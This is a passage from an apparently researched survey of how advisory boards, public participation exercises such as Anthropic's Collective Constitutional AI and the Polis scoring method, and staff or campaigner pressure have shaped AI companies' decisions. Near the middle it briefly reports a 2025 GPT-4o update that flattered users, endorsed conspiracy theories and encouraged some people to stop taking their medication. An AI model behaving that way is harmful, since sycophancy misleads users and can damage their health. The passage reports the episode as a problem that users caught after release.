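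All eight members of the council opposed the plan when OpenAI briefed them on it in January 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that AI erotica could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would find a way to access it. One member, thinking of people who had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT, said that OpenAI risked creating a "sexy suicide coach". The company had told the council that it intended to proceed despite the members' concerns.

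OpenAI first planned to release the feature in December 2025, and then in the first quarter of 2026. At the start of March it postponed the launch again, saying it wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, as Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* reports. It still meant to release the feature eventually, but in late March it shelved the plan indefinitely.

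### Why OpenAI shelved it

The council was one of several possible causes. Another was OpenAI's age-estimation software, which at one point mistook about 12% of minors for adults. Around 100 million people under 18 use ChatGPT each week, so up to 12 million could have reached the erotic chats. OpenAI replied that its software met industry standards and that no such system is foolproof. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives the error rate as about 10%, which would make little difference to the problem. It also reports that models trained on sexual material produced illegal content that was hard to filter out.

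Some employees questioned whether the product fitted OpenAI's mission to benefit humanity. Investors asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little extra revenue. OpenAI was also facing at least eight lawsuits over users' deaths and had listed them among the main risks to its business. It was changing strategy too, and in the same week it closed its video app, Sora, which used a lot of computing power for the revenue it earned, and turned towards a "super app" for work.

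The closure of Sora shows that OpenAI was dropping consumer products that week for reasons of cost and focus, which counts against crediting the council with the decision. The council's unanimous objection was also not enough by itself, since OpenAI heard it in January and kept going for two more months.

On the other hand, the company's stated reason for waiting is close to what the council had said. AFP's *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted long-term research on explicit conversations and emotional attachments before making any decision. This could be a dignified way to drop an unpopular project, but the company could have cited the age checks or its new priorities instead. The council may also have influenced the decision through the press. The Wall Street Journal published the council's objection in March, before the shelving, and the phrase "sexy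 suicide coach" would probably have troubled an investor worried about reputation. Most likely, the council strengthened an existing case for shelving the project, based on money, engineering and lawsuits.

By September 2026, the feature had been on hold for about six months. *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), an article in the Brazilian newspaper Crítica, says that OpenAI had set no release date and that ChatGPT still restricted erotic content. OpenAI has postponed the feature but has not abandoned it. If OpenAI goes ahead with the research, the council should ask who will do it and what finding would rule the feature out.

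### Resignation and publicity

Unlike the SPICE panel, an advisory board rarely controls money or anything else its company needs. If the company ignores its advice, members can resign or tell the public.

Resignation works best when many members leave together and the public knows why. Axon could easily have replaced one dissenter, but when nine of the twelve members resigned, the board had neither a majority nor much credibility. Members can use this sanction only once, and they lose their access when they do. When Axon returned to face recognition, Friedman was criticising the trial in the press and no longer had a board member's right to question the engineers. The company had also replaced the board with a weaker one. A member thinking of resigning has to judge whether the present dispute matters more than all the later ones.

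What board members can publish depends on their contract with the company. Friedman and colleagues could publish their account of the drone project because Axon had already made the project public, and the company had also agreed to a report on the vote. Under the same agreements, a member who resigned over a product that Axon had kept secret could not have explained what was wrong with it. A newspaper reported the views of members of OpenAI's council, but leaks are a poor substitute for publication because they are usually incomplete, and a company that suffers one may tell its advisers less next time.

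Smith gave a reason on Reddit for not letting the board bind the company. He wrote that Axon had deliberately chosen people who were sceptical of the police, and that a board with governing rights would need more members on the other side, which would defeat its purpose. This is a fair objection to a veto but a weaker one to a power of delay, because a board that can only make the company wait does not govern it. If each new use of a weapon had started a 60-day waiting period, Axon could still have proposed drones for schools, but it could not have committed itself in the week after Uvalde, when Smith said, "I'm done waiting for politicians to solve this problem".

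Requiring the company to reply to its board is easier still. Axon's board asked the company to respond publicly to its first report, including the recommendations on face recognition. A written reply gives outsiders a record of what the company promised, and careful readers of Axon's reply could see from the words "at this time" that its promise might be temporary. The company making the companion chatbot might have to publish its reasons whenever it rejected the board's advice on memory or unprompted messages.

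### Whether a board lends respectability

Critics of such boards say that a company benefits from the members' reputations whether or not it listens to their advice. OpenAI's timing lends this some support, because anyone who heard about the well-being council and the erotica plan on the same day could easily have assumed that the experts had approved the plan.

In April 2018 about 40 civil rights and civil liberties groups wrote to the new members of Axon's board. They called real-time face recognition on body cameras categorically unethical and said that a process that did not centre on people from the most heavily policed communities would "have no legitimacy". Most of the civil liberties and racial justice advocates Axon invited to join the board declined, some of them because of the non-disclosure agreements.

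Those who joined replied that the agreements had made Axon's staff more candid and had not stopped members from speaking publicly about the company or its technology in general. When they resigned, they still thought serving had been worthwhile for a time. They had influenced some products, and seeing what a police supplier was thinking of making had helped them inform the public and legislators. One of the nine, Jennifer Lynch, worked for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had signed the critical letter in 2018. Danielle Citron, a law professor, told Protocol she believed Smith really wanted fewer people to die from bullets.

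Their reply is persuasive for the years when Axon listened, and the report on the drone project has lasting value because any city considering an armed drone can use its list of safeguards and the majority's reasons for thinking them inadequate. The reply would be much weaker for a board that worked in secret, because the company would gain respectability and the public would learn nothing.

Even people who worked with the board do not think boards are enough. Max Isaacs, a lawyer at the Policing Project, told The Markup that relying on companies to set up boards to deal with the harms of their own products was "very problematic". Ryan Calo, another of the nine, said that ethics is good but "law needs to be a backstop". The board itself recommended that the drones and face recognition should require authorisation from legislators, whatever Axon's experts thought.

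The letter's complaint about who was missing from the board is harder to answer. The board never claimed to represent everyone Axon's products affect. In 2019 it said it had "at least one member from affected communities" and that a group of eleven people has inherent limits. It also insisted that Axon's real customers were the communities the police serve, which led Axon to set up a Community Advisory Coalition of local leaders. By 2023 Axon had replaced both the coalition and the ethics board with the council that its own executive leads, according to a shareholder proposal quoted in The Markup.

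## Asking the public

A board of eleven people can't speak for everyone who will use a product or live with its effects. Some AI companies have therefore put questions directly to members of the public, usually about a thousand at a time. How much influence this gives people depends on what the company asks and whether it has to act on the answers.

### Arnstein's ladder

In a 1969 article about American city planning, Sherry Arnstein ranked forms of public participation on a ladder of eight rungs. She called the bottom two non-participation and the next three tokenism. Only the top three give the public a share of power. The way the company with the companion chatbot deals with the public could fall on any of the eight rungs.

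| Rung | What the company might do |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Manipulation | Set up a parents' panel so that it can quote the panel in its advertising |
| 2. Therapy | Invite worried parents to a class on why their fears are mistaken |
| 3. Informing | Tell families what the chatbot remembers |
| 4. Consultation | Ask families what it should remember |
| 5. Placation | Give families two seats on a committee where staff can outvote them |
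| 6. Partnership | Change the memory only when staff and families agree |
| 7. Delegated power | Let a families' committee decide about memory |
| 8. Citizen control | Hand the service over to its users to own and run |

The ladder ranks only how much power the public has, so a higher rung does not necessarily produce a better product. Users in full control of the chatbot might vote for the unprompted messages that psychologists worry about. But the ladder is useful for checking a company's claims, because "we involved the public" could describe any rung.

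### Where the labs stood

For *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), interviewers from the Ada Lovelace Institute spoke to nine practitioners at AI companies and three outside experts about public participation between September 2022 and January 2023. Most of the practitioners listed methods they had heard of but could say little about using them. They mentioned consultation most often, generally with experts and usually about a product's design or usability. Public examples were rare, but Google DeepMind had held a citizens' jury with Britain's Royal Society of Arts, and Meta had run citizens' assemblies on climate misinformation.

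Groves and colleagues sorted the methods into Arnstein's three groups. They put citizens' juries and cooperatives under citizen power, workshops and user testing under tokenism, and surveys under non-participation. Arnstein had counted surveys as consultation. The type of method also doesn't determine how much power the public gets, since a company can ignore a citizens' jury or promise to follow a survey.

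The practitioners liked the idea of participation but described several obstacles. It costs money before it produces anything, and few of them had training in social science or experience with community groups. Often nobody was responsible for it, and the company did not reward those who took it on. Publishing the results could give away methods to competitors or attract criticism. People working on general-purpose models also found it hard to explain to participants what they were being asked about. One interviewee had gathered members of the public to discuss AI models in general, but the company saw no useful result.

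The sample is small. Groves and colleagues sent 47 personal invitations and reached only companies in Europe and North America, and they would have liked to interview more people at the largest ones. But most interviewees were already interested in the subject, and even they could hardly name a project, so there were probably few. The interviews also took place around the launch of ChatGPT, before the best-known experiments.

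### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic's is the most thoroughly documented of these. The company trains its Claude models partly with a constitution, a list of written principles. For each of a large set of prompts, the model produces two responses, and another model picks the one that better fits a principle. The picks guide further training. Anthropic's staff had written the constitution, but in 2023 they and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had members of the public write another. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure.

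1. A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers accepted only people who had some familiarity with generative AI.
2. Participants used Polis, an online platform on which people submit short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on those of others. The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with, seven of them based on Anthropic's constitution. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes.
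3. The Collective Intelligence Project removed duplicates and statements it judged hateful, meaningless, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275.
4. The organisers ranked the statements by a score for agreement across opinion groups. They worked down the list until they had 95 separate ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution.
5. They merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful", for example, became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
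6. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, and kept everything else the same.

Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023) lists 75 principles, compared with 58 in the company's version. About half the ideas overlap. The public's list puts more weight on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and more often describes what a model should do than what it should avoid.

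Anthropic's staff made many small choices. They set the length of the public's constitution by counting the ideas in Anthropic's own, because they knew training worked with a document of that size. They also merged repeated statements, though Anthropic concedes in its own account, *Collective Constitutional AI*, that keeping the repeats might have represented majority opinion better. Anthropic published the data and explained most of these choices, so outsiders can rerun the analysis with different ones.

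### The consensus score

Polis first looks for groups of people who vote alike. It places every participant on a two-dimensional map according to their votes and has an algorithm divide the map into between two and five clusters. In Anthropic's exercise it found two. Polis then estimates, for each group, the chance that a member would agree with a given statement:

*(agree votes in the group + 1) / (all votes in the group + 2)*

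*Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) gives this formula. "All votes" includes passes, so indifference lowers the estimate. The added 1 and 2 set the estimate at one half before anyone votes and keep a few early votes from pushing it to 0 or 100%. The score is all the groups' estimates multiplied together.

Suppose group A has 100 voters and group B has 50, and everyone votes on two statements.

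| Statement | Group A | Group B | Everyone | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate support in both | 75 agree: 76/102 = 0.745 | 36 agree: 37/52 = 0.712 | 111 of 150 | 0.53 |
| Strong support in one | 98 agree: 99/102 = 0.971 | 15 agree: 16/52 = 0.308 | 113 of 150 | 0.30 |

The second statement would narrowly win an ordinary vote, but the first wins easily on the Polis score. Multiplication lets a group that dislikes a statement pull the score down, however enthusiastic the other group is. *Group Informed Consensus*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the organisation behind Polis, describes this as protection against the tyranny of the majority.

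Neither statement would have entered the public constitution. The lowest score among the statements included was 0.723, which with two groups requires about 85% agreement in each. People agreed on a great deal, since the average statement scored 0.64, but a threshold this high selects statements that hardly anyone disputes. The groups split over a statement that the AI should put the common good before individual preferences, and over another that it should do the reverse. The constitution includes neither, so a model trained on it has no public guidance on the matter.

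Polis's score can rank a statement that most of one group doesn't support above one that most of both groups support. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one group has 70 members, the other has 30, and two statements each have 60 supporters in all. Without the added 1 and 2, a statement with 60% support in both groups scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A statement supported by all 30 people in the small group, but only 30 of the 70 in the large one, scores 1 × 0.43 = 0.43, so Polis would rank it higher. Remesh, a similar platform, scores a statement by its support in the group that supports it least, and would rank the first statement higher, by 0.60 to 0.43.

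Blair and colleagues object more generally to relying on a single division into groups, which can miss other disagreements that matter. Disabled people in Anthropic's exercise, for instance, could have been spread across both clusters, and the score would then not have protected them as a group. One alternative that Blair and colleagues propose uses no fixed groups. A statement scores high if it has support from many people who disagree with one another about other statements. In their tests, this measure was also much less sensitive to missing votes, which are common because few participants vote on everything.

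### What the public's constitution changed

The two models did equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model was less biased in all nine categories, including disability, on a test of whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question leaves out the necessary facts. Raters who talked to both models found them about equally helpful. Huang and colleagues report a barely significant advantage in harmlessness for the model trained on Anthropic's constitution, whereas Anthropic's account reports no significant difference. The table in the paper labels the same score "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so it is safest to treat the models as equal on this measure.

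The two models differed in tone. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists think it was real, while the other model refused to answer. The public's model declined political questions more often, so its answers were two or three percentage points less like those of Americans of every political persuasion. This is an odd result for a model that Americans helped to shape, but it is consistent with their request for impartiality.

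Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution. They also trained both models on the same prompts, though some had little to do with the public's principles. Anthropic says this was probably a mistake. But the experiment shows that a lab can turn public statements into training without making the model worse. Anthropic's engineers found the training harder than expected, and one early version replied to "hey" by apologizing for its harmful earlier responses.

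The research had a small effect on Anthropic's products. The company added a principle from it, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for Claude 3, which was released in 2024. The research therefore passes the second test of influence for one principle out of 75.

### OpenAI's grants and surveys

In May 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in democratic ways of setting rules for AI systems. One grant supported *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023), which produced policies for AI by ranking people's responses by their lowest support in any demographic group. The researchers acknowledged that this captures only a narrow idea of consensus. They proposed a more general formula with adjustable settings, which lets whoever runs the process rank responses by overall support, by support in the least favourable group, or by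 something in between. That choice can determine which policy wins.

OpenAI then turned to its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed proposed rules and the behaviour of models. For *Collective alignment* (August 2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide and compared their views with the Spec. Respondents largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI changed some of its rules where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that agreement was 80% and that the changes included the guidelines on generating political content.

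According to LLMBase, the participants came originally from more than 50 countries. This is a wider range than Anthropic's, but it averages about 20 people per country, too few to represent any of them. OpenAI's staff decided which disagreements justified a change and which to set aside, so the exercise was consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. But the Spec is public, so anyone can compare the versions before and after the survey. The second test of influence requires such a record, and most of the cases in earlier sections lack one.

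A later statement, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, says the company is investing in more work of this kind to help keep people in control of AI. The statement does not commit OpenAI to accepting the results.

### Rules for a model that already exists

The chief limitation of these exercises is that the companies asked how a model should behave but hardly ever whether to build it. Anthropic took the chatbot for granted when it invited people to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" The moderators also removed statements about what the product could do or who could use it. One participant, for example, had written that people with a criminal record should have only restricted access to AI. That proposal concerns the release of a technology, which the procedure excluded.

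The companies can reasonably defend asking only about the model's behaviour. Training uses a constitution to choose between two possible responses, so the constitution can make a model more respectful but can't decide who gets an account. Collecting votes on matters that the training could not affect would have been misleading. Companies also get clearer answers when they ask about something specific. An interviewee at a large company told Groves and colleagues that working on a particular product keeps the conversation focused.

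A lab can ask the public a specific question about whether to build something. "Should we make a chatbot that offers friendship to people under 18?" is clearer than most of the statements on Polis. The SPICE funders consulted the public before they released the money for the balloon, and an AI lab could do the same before it allocated computing power to a research project. The lab would have to be willing to accept a no, and a company has more to lose from that answer than from a request for politeness.

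Some people would leave the larger question to elected governments. One outside expert Groves and colleagues interviewed called setting the terms on which people live together "the realm of the political". A thousand survey respondents have no authority to approve a technology for a country, but neither do the executives who would otherwise decide alone, and the executives decide first.

### Participation washing

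Critics use the term "participation washing" for exercises that give a company credit for involving people but give those people no influence. The term also covers using participants as cheap labour. A project may describe marginalised groups as partners when their real role is to supply data or find faults in a product, sometimes without pay or recognition.

Two of the practitioners whom Groves and colleagues interviewed brought up the term themselves. Another recalled being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants, and described how a company might talk to a few black people, hear that a product was fine and declare itself responsible. Groves and colleagues conclude that participation in the labs gave the public no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the companies.

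This criticism only partly applies to Anthropic's experiment. The company published the statements it rejected, admitted mistakes and reported results that were unfavorable to the public's model. A company that only wanted publicity would have had little reason to do this. But publication doesn't move the exercise up the ladder, because Anthropic could still use as much of the public's constitution as it liked.

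Treating all participants equally is not enough either. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, apply social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine people's preferences, to the control of AI. One of the theory's basic conditions is that a procedure should not favour one person's vote over another's, which a company can satisfy by ignoring everyone. Bachmann and colleagues therefore want measures of whether participants' input improves the outcome by the participants' own standards. One simple check is to produce one result with the input and another without it, then ask the participants which they prefer. Anthropic had the two models needed for such a test, but the raters who compared them judged helpfulness and harmlessness, and were not the people who had written the principles.

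Before taking part, people can ask the company which decision is still open, what it currently plans to do, and what result would change that plan. An invitation without answers to these questions is probably for participation at rung four or below.

### Doubts about public competence

Anthropic's trial runs gave sceptics some evidence. When participants were not screened or shown examples, they submitted confused and irrelevant statements, including one about going on vacation. The organisers then recruited only people who had both talked about generative AI with friends or family and read about it in the news. This improved the statements but excluded many people whom AI will affect. According to a survey that Huang and colleagues cite, 42% of Americans had neither heard of ChatGPT nor used it as of March 2023.

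The better remedy for ignorance is to give people time and information. In public deliberation, selected members of the public learn about a question, discuss it and then state what they want. Polis provides little deliberation, because participants vote on one another's statements without discussing them. Workshops like those for SPICE provide more, but they cost much more per person than a survey, so they usually involve dozens of people, while Polis can include a thousand. A lab could use workshops to develop the questions and a larger survey to find out how common each answer is.

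Many decisions also need less technical knowledge than they seem to. Bachmann and colleagues accept that few people have a view on the architecture of a neural network. But people may well have a view on how much energy it uses or whether anyone can explain its decisions. Advocacy groups with technical staff could represent the public on the details. The remaining danger is that developers will call a choice technical to keep it to themselves. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that a council of citizens, advised by experts, should decide who gets a say in which decisions.

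Users also notice problems that experts miss. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI's tests had not caught this, according to *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026). Users complained on social media, and the company withdrew the update after about a week.

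### Decisions that a lab could open up

Bachmann and colleagues identify the points in the development of an AI system where people outside the company could have a say. They match each point with methods that social choice theorists have already studied.

| Decision | What the public could settle | How to combine the answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether to allow the use at all | What the system must achieve before release | A vote on which measures to use, and the median answer for each threshold |
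| Data | The mix of sources, and kinds of material to leave out | Each person divides up the whole, and a formula balances the results |
| Labels | What to do when annotators disagree | Majority vote, or keeping the full range of answers |
| Design and training goals | How far to trade accuracy for lower energy use or clearer explanations | A vote among workable designs, or a veto on unacceptable ones |
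| Principles for behaviour | Which values go into the constitution | A method for choosing a set that represents different groups fairly |
| Release | Whether the system has met the thresholds | An explicit decision by the group |

The exercises by Anthropic and OpenAI belong in the fifth row. A different method would have produced a different constitution there too. If the organisers had chosen principles in proportion to each group's size, the constitution might have included both sides of the argument about the common good, and the model would have needed a rule for handling the conflict. The recordings of stuttered speech would fit the third row, since a majority vote would hide the disagreement between listeners.

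The first row matters most for safety by design. Bachmann and colleagues allow for a simple yes or no, but concentrate on conditional approval, in which people state what would make a system acceptable to them. Suppose the company with the companion chatbot asks five representatives of families how large a rise in loneliness among teenage users would be too much, and they answer 0, 1, 2, 3 and 20 percentage points. The average is 5.2 and the median is 2. If the fifth person says 80 instead, to make a launch more likely, the average jumps to 17.2 but the median stays at 2. The median is therefore hard for one participant to manipulate. The company could test the chatbot against it before release, and the stage gate would have a stopping condition set by people outside the company.

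Bachmann and colleagues want a separate approval for each use, since parents might accept a homework tutor and reject a companion built on the same model. They have not tried this in a company. They do not settle who should count as affected, and they know of no established method for choosing the measures and thresholds together. The mathematics can show whether a procedure combines views fairly, but the company still has to agree to be bound by the result.

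People may change their minds about a product once they have lived with it, so approval before release is not enough either. Dai and colleagues argue that people in a democracy must be able to withdraw their consent, and that researchers working on "democratic" AI have rarely considered what happens after release. Complaints about GPT-4o's flattery worked partly because it affected so many users and made entertaining screenshots, but a teenager's growing dependence on a chatbot is less likely to go viral.

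Dai and colleagues therefore propose a permanent system for collecting individual reports and looking for patterns in them, modelled on the American system for reporting vaccine side effects. A single report of a side effect proves little, but analysis of many helped to establish that the Covid vaccines raised the risk of heart inflammation in younger men. By contrast, the US consumer finance regulator passes complaints to the banks concerned, which must answer them, and Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has resulted from the complaints as a whole. A company that runs such a system itself can act quickly on the results, but it can also ignore them. An outside body would know less about the product but could go to the press or to court. For the companion chatbot, parents as well as users would need to be able to report, and the company would have to say beforehand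 how many similar reports would make it switch off a feature.

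## Pressure from staff, researchers and campaigners

A company can choose not to run a survey or appoint a board, but people it never consulted can still affect its research by withholding something it needs or persuading others to do so.

| What they withhold | Who can do it | Why it is costly to ignore | When a lab can ignore it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour | Researchers and engineers | Few people can do the work, and those who leave may join a rival | Jobs are scarce, or few staff are willing to leave |
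| Reputation | Journalists, critics, staff who speak out | Recruits, investors and politicians follow the news | Rivals are doing the same thing |
| Publication | Editors and reviewers | Academics need papers for jobs and grants | The work goes straight into a product |
| Custom | Subscribers, businesses, governments | The company loses revenue | The buyer who wants the work is bigger than those who object |
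| Legal permission | Courts, regulators, legislators | Carrying on would be illegal | The case lasts longer than the project |

Campaigners rarely control any of these, so they mostly try to persuade people who do. Staff control their own labour and know what the company is doing. In 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in an open letter that, without effective government oversight, they were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. According to The Hill, they also complained that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies.

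### Project Maven

Project Maven is a Pentagon programme that began by using AI to identify objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. In April about 4,000 employees signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that said "Google should not be in the business of war". *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons* (Castelino, 2018) reports that a dozen employees then resigned. More than 90 academics supported them in a public letter, according to Stanford CIS's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract*.

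On 1 June Google told staff it would not renew the contract. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, reportedly said the backlash had been bad for the company (Android Authority, *Google to end controversial military AI work after employee backlash*, 2018). Google continued the work until the 18-month contract ended in March 2019. The Intercept (2018) reports that Google did not rule out other military AI contracts.

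The protest came after Google had taken the work on, but it probably changed the company's decision on renewing the contract. Google also had commercial reasons to give way, because the contract was tiny next to its advertising revenue and good AI researchers were hard to replace. Google left the project, as the staff had asked, but the Pentagon kept the programme, so the protest did not stop the military from analysing drone footage with AI. Other technology giants had wanted the contract, as The Intercept (2019) reports, and Palantir, a data analysis company, later took over a large part of the work.

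Later in June 2018 Google published AI principles. It promised not to build AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms, though it said it would still work with the military in areas such as cybersecurity. This promise went further than giving up one contract because it also covered future work.

The promise lasted six years and eight months, about as long as Axon's on face matching. On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole passage on applications it would not pursue. According to the Jersey Evening Post (2025), Google now promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms" instead. When Love, Solon and Alba (2025) asked for comment for *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, Google referred them to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. That is a serious argument, and some people who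 opposed Maven may have come to accept it after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But Google could delete the pledge on its own because it had made no agreement with anyone who could object. Staff who win such a pledge could also ask for a notice period, so that the company must announce any change some months before it takes effect.

### The 2026 Pentagon contract

In spring 2026 Google agreed to let the US military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed a letter opposing the deal when news of it leaked, and the number later reached about 1,000. Google did not give way this time, and told staff that it "proudly" works with the military, according to Nolan's *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026).

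The contract says the models are not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts told Nolan the Pentagon has no enforceable duty to respect those limits. One added that Google must remove technical safeguards that stop the government from doing something lawful. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called it "shameful".

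Staff had less bargaining power than in 2018. A former employee who resigned over Maven blames layoffs, and says Google also learned from that protest and shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. Many employees did not know about the contract because Google never clearly told them.

Refusing was also riskier for Google in 2026 than in 2018, when it stood to lose one small contract. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk" and told the military and its contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic challenged the label in court. Google could now expect the government to punish it too if it refused.

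OpenAI's version of the deal shows that pressure can still work when it comes from several groups. Staff objected, at least one senior employee resigned and some customers boycotted ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement and said the company would renegotiate parts of it. Based on the evidence available to the experts Nolan interviewed, OpenAI's terms appear stricter than Google's, although OpenAI has published only a small part of the contract. The customers may have had more influence than the staff because ChatGPT subscribers can cancel quickly.

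### Microsoft and the Israeli military unit

Microsoft went further in 2025 and withdrew services that a military customer was already using. In August, the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Employees in a group called No Azure for Apartheid had been demanding for more than a year that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military. After the report, they set up a protest camp at Microsoft's headquarters, and some occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft dismissed several of the employees.

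Microsoft also hired a law firm to investigate. On 25 September Smith told staff that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. He said it had done so because its terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians, and he thanked the Guardian for its reporting.

The journalists probably had the most influence. A review Microsoft published in May 2025 had found no evidence that the Israeli military was breaking the company's terms, and the staff protests had not changed that conclusion. The Guardian supplied facts that Microsoft lacked or had not looked for. The protesters made the story harder to ignore, and some employees may have helped reporters, but the protesters did not get what they had asked for because Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military.

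The Guardian also reported that the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud within days of the first story and planned to transfer it to Amazon's. If so, the surveillance continued. Microsoft's decision still showed that a cloud company can enforce its terms against an army, and campaigners can cite it as a precedent to the next supplier.

### The paper on faces and criminality

Researchers have some power over one another through publication. In May 2020 Harrisburg University in Pennsylvania announced software that it said could predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were likely to be a criminal. The university claimed that the software was 80% accurate and had no racial bias, and said that Springer Nature would publish a paper on it. In June the Coalition for Critical Technology organised an open letter against publication, and more than 2,000 researchers and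 other experts signed it.

Their scientific argument was about the labels that mark people as criminals in the training data. Nobody has a list of everyone who has committed a crime, so such software learns from records of arrests and convictions, which also depend on where the police patrol and whom the courts convict. Suppose two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 residents, of whom 50 have broken the law. If the police catch 40% of the offenders in one and 10% in the other, the records will list 20 criminals in the first and five in the second. Software trained on these records will learn that people who look like residents of the first neighbourhood are four times as likely to be criminals. Testing it on new photographs will not reveal the mistake, because the labels in the test come from the same police. For the same reason, a claim of "no racial bias" means little if the researchers used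 those labels to measure bias.

The letter also made a moral argument that applied whatever the software's error rate. It argued that claims to read character from faces have long been used to justify racist treatment, that police would use the software on the communities they already watch most closely, and that each published study makes the next one seem respectable. It asked Springer to withdraw any offer to publish, to condemn the use of criminal justice statistics to predict criminality, and to acknowledge its own part in encouraging such work. It also asked other publishers to refuse similar papers.

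Springer replied that it had never accepted the paper. It said that the authors had submitted the paper to a conference whose proceedings it publishes, that the series editor decided to reject it on 16 June after peer review, and that the authors were told on 22 June. The letter appeared that week, so by this account it cannot have caused the rejection. But critics had been attacking the university's announcement since May, and the editor may well have noticed. Springer kept the reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the reviewers raised the same objection. Its statement did not respond to the demand to condemn this kind of research.

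The letter may have had more effect on people who were considering similar work, but that effect would leave no record. The letter also had better prospects than most protests, because an editor can reject one bad paper and lose almost nothing. Editors have no such power over a company that wants to sell the software without publishing anything.

### The six-month pause

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include "all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs would not agree. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would audit.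 The letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May.

No major lab announced a pause. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. OpenAI may therefore have done part of what the letter asked, but for its own reasons and without letting anyone check. In May Google announced that it was training Gemini, a competitor to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2 and Meta released Llama 2, neither of which clearly broke the proposed limit. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, launched an AI company, xAI, the same month.

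The pause did not happen, but the labs made some safety promises in those six months. Seven companies agreed with the White House in July to test models before release and let outsiders take part in the testing, and Anthropic published its safety framework in September. The letter may have helped by worrying politicians, and some signatories had mainly wanted to prompt regulators to act or to alert the public.

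The list of prominent signatories helps to explain why. It includes three research scientists from DeepMind but nobody from OpenAI or Anthropic. Most of the others were academics, campaigners or heads of other companies, who could give the labs bad publicity but could not withhold staff, money or permission. A lab that stopped alone would also have fallen behind the others. Labs that defend their work by saying someone else will do it are often guessing, but here competitors plainly were doing it.

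Other critics of the industry also objected to the letter, including Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose paper on language models is the first work the letter cites. They said the letter focused on imagined future minds and neglected harm that AI companies were already causing to workers and minorities.

### Campaigns against superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organised a shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would remain until there was broad scientific consensus that such systems could be built safely and controllably, and strong public support. Unlike the pause letter, the statement set conditions for lifting the ban instead of a date. But it did not say who would judge whether scientists agreed or how much public support would be enough,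 both of which a stage gate has to specify. The signatories ranged from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump. No country has enacted such a ban. Berkowitz (2026) mentions in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that by September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning to make the most advanced AI illegal in the United States.

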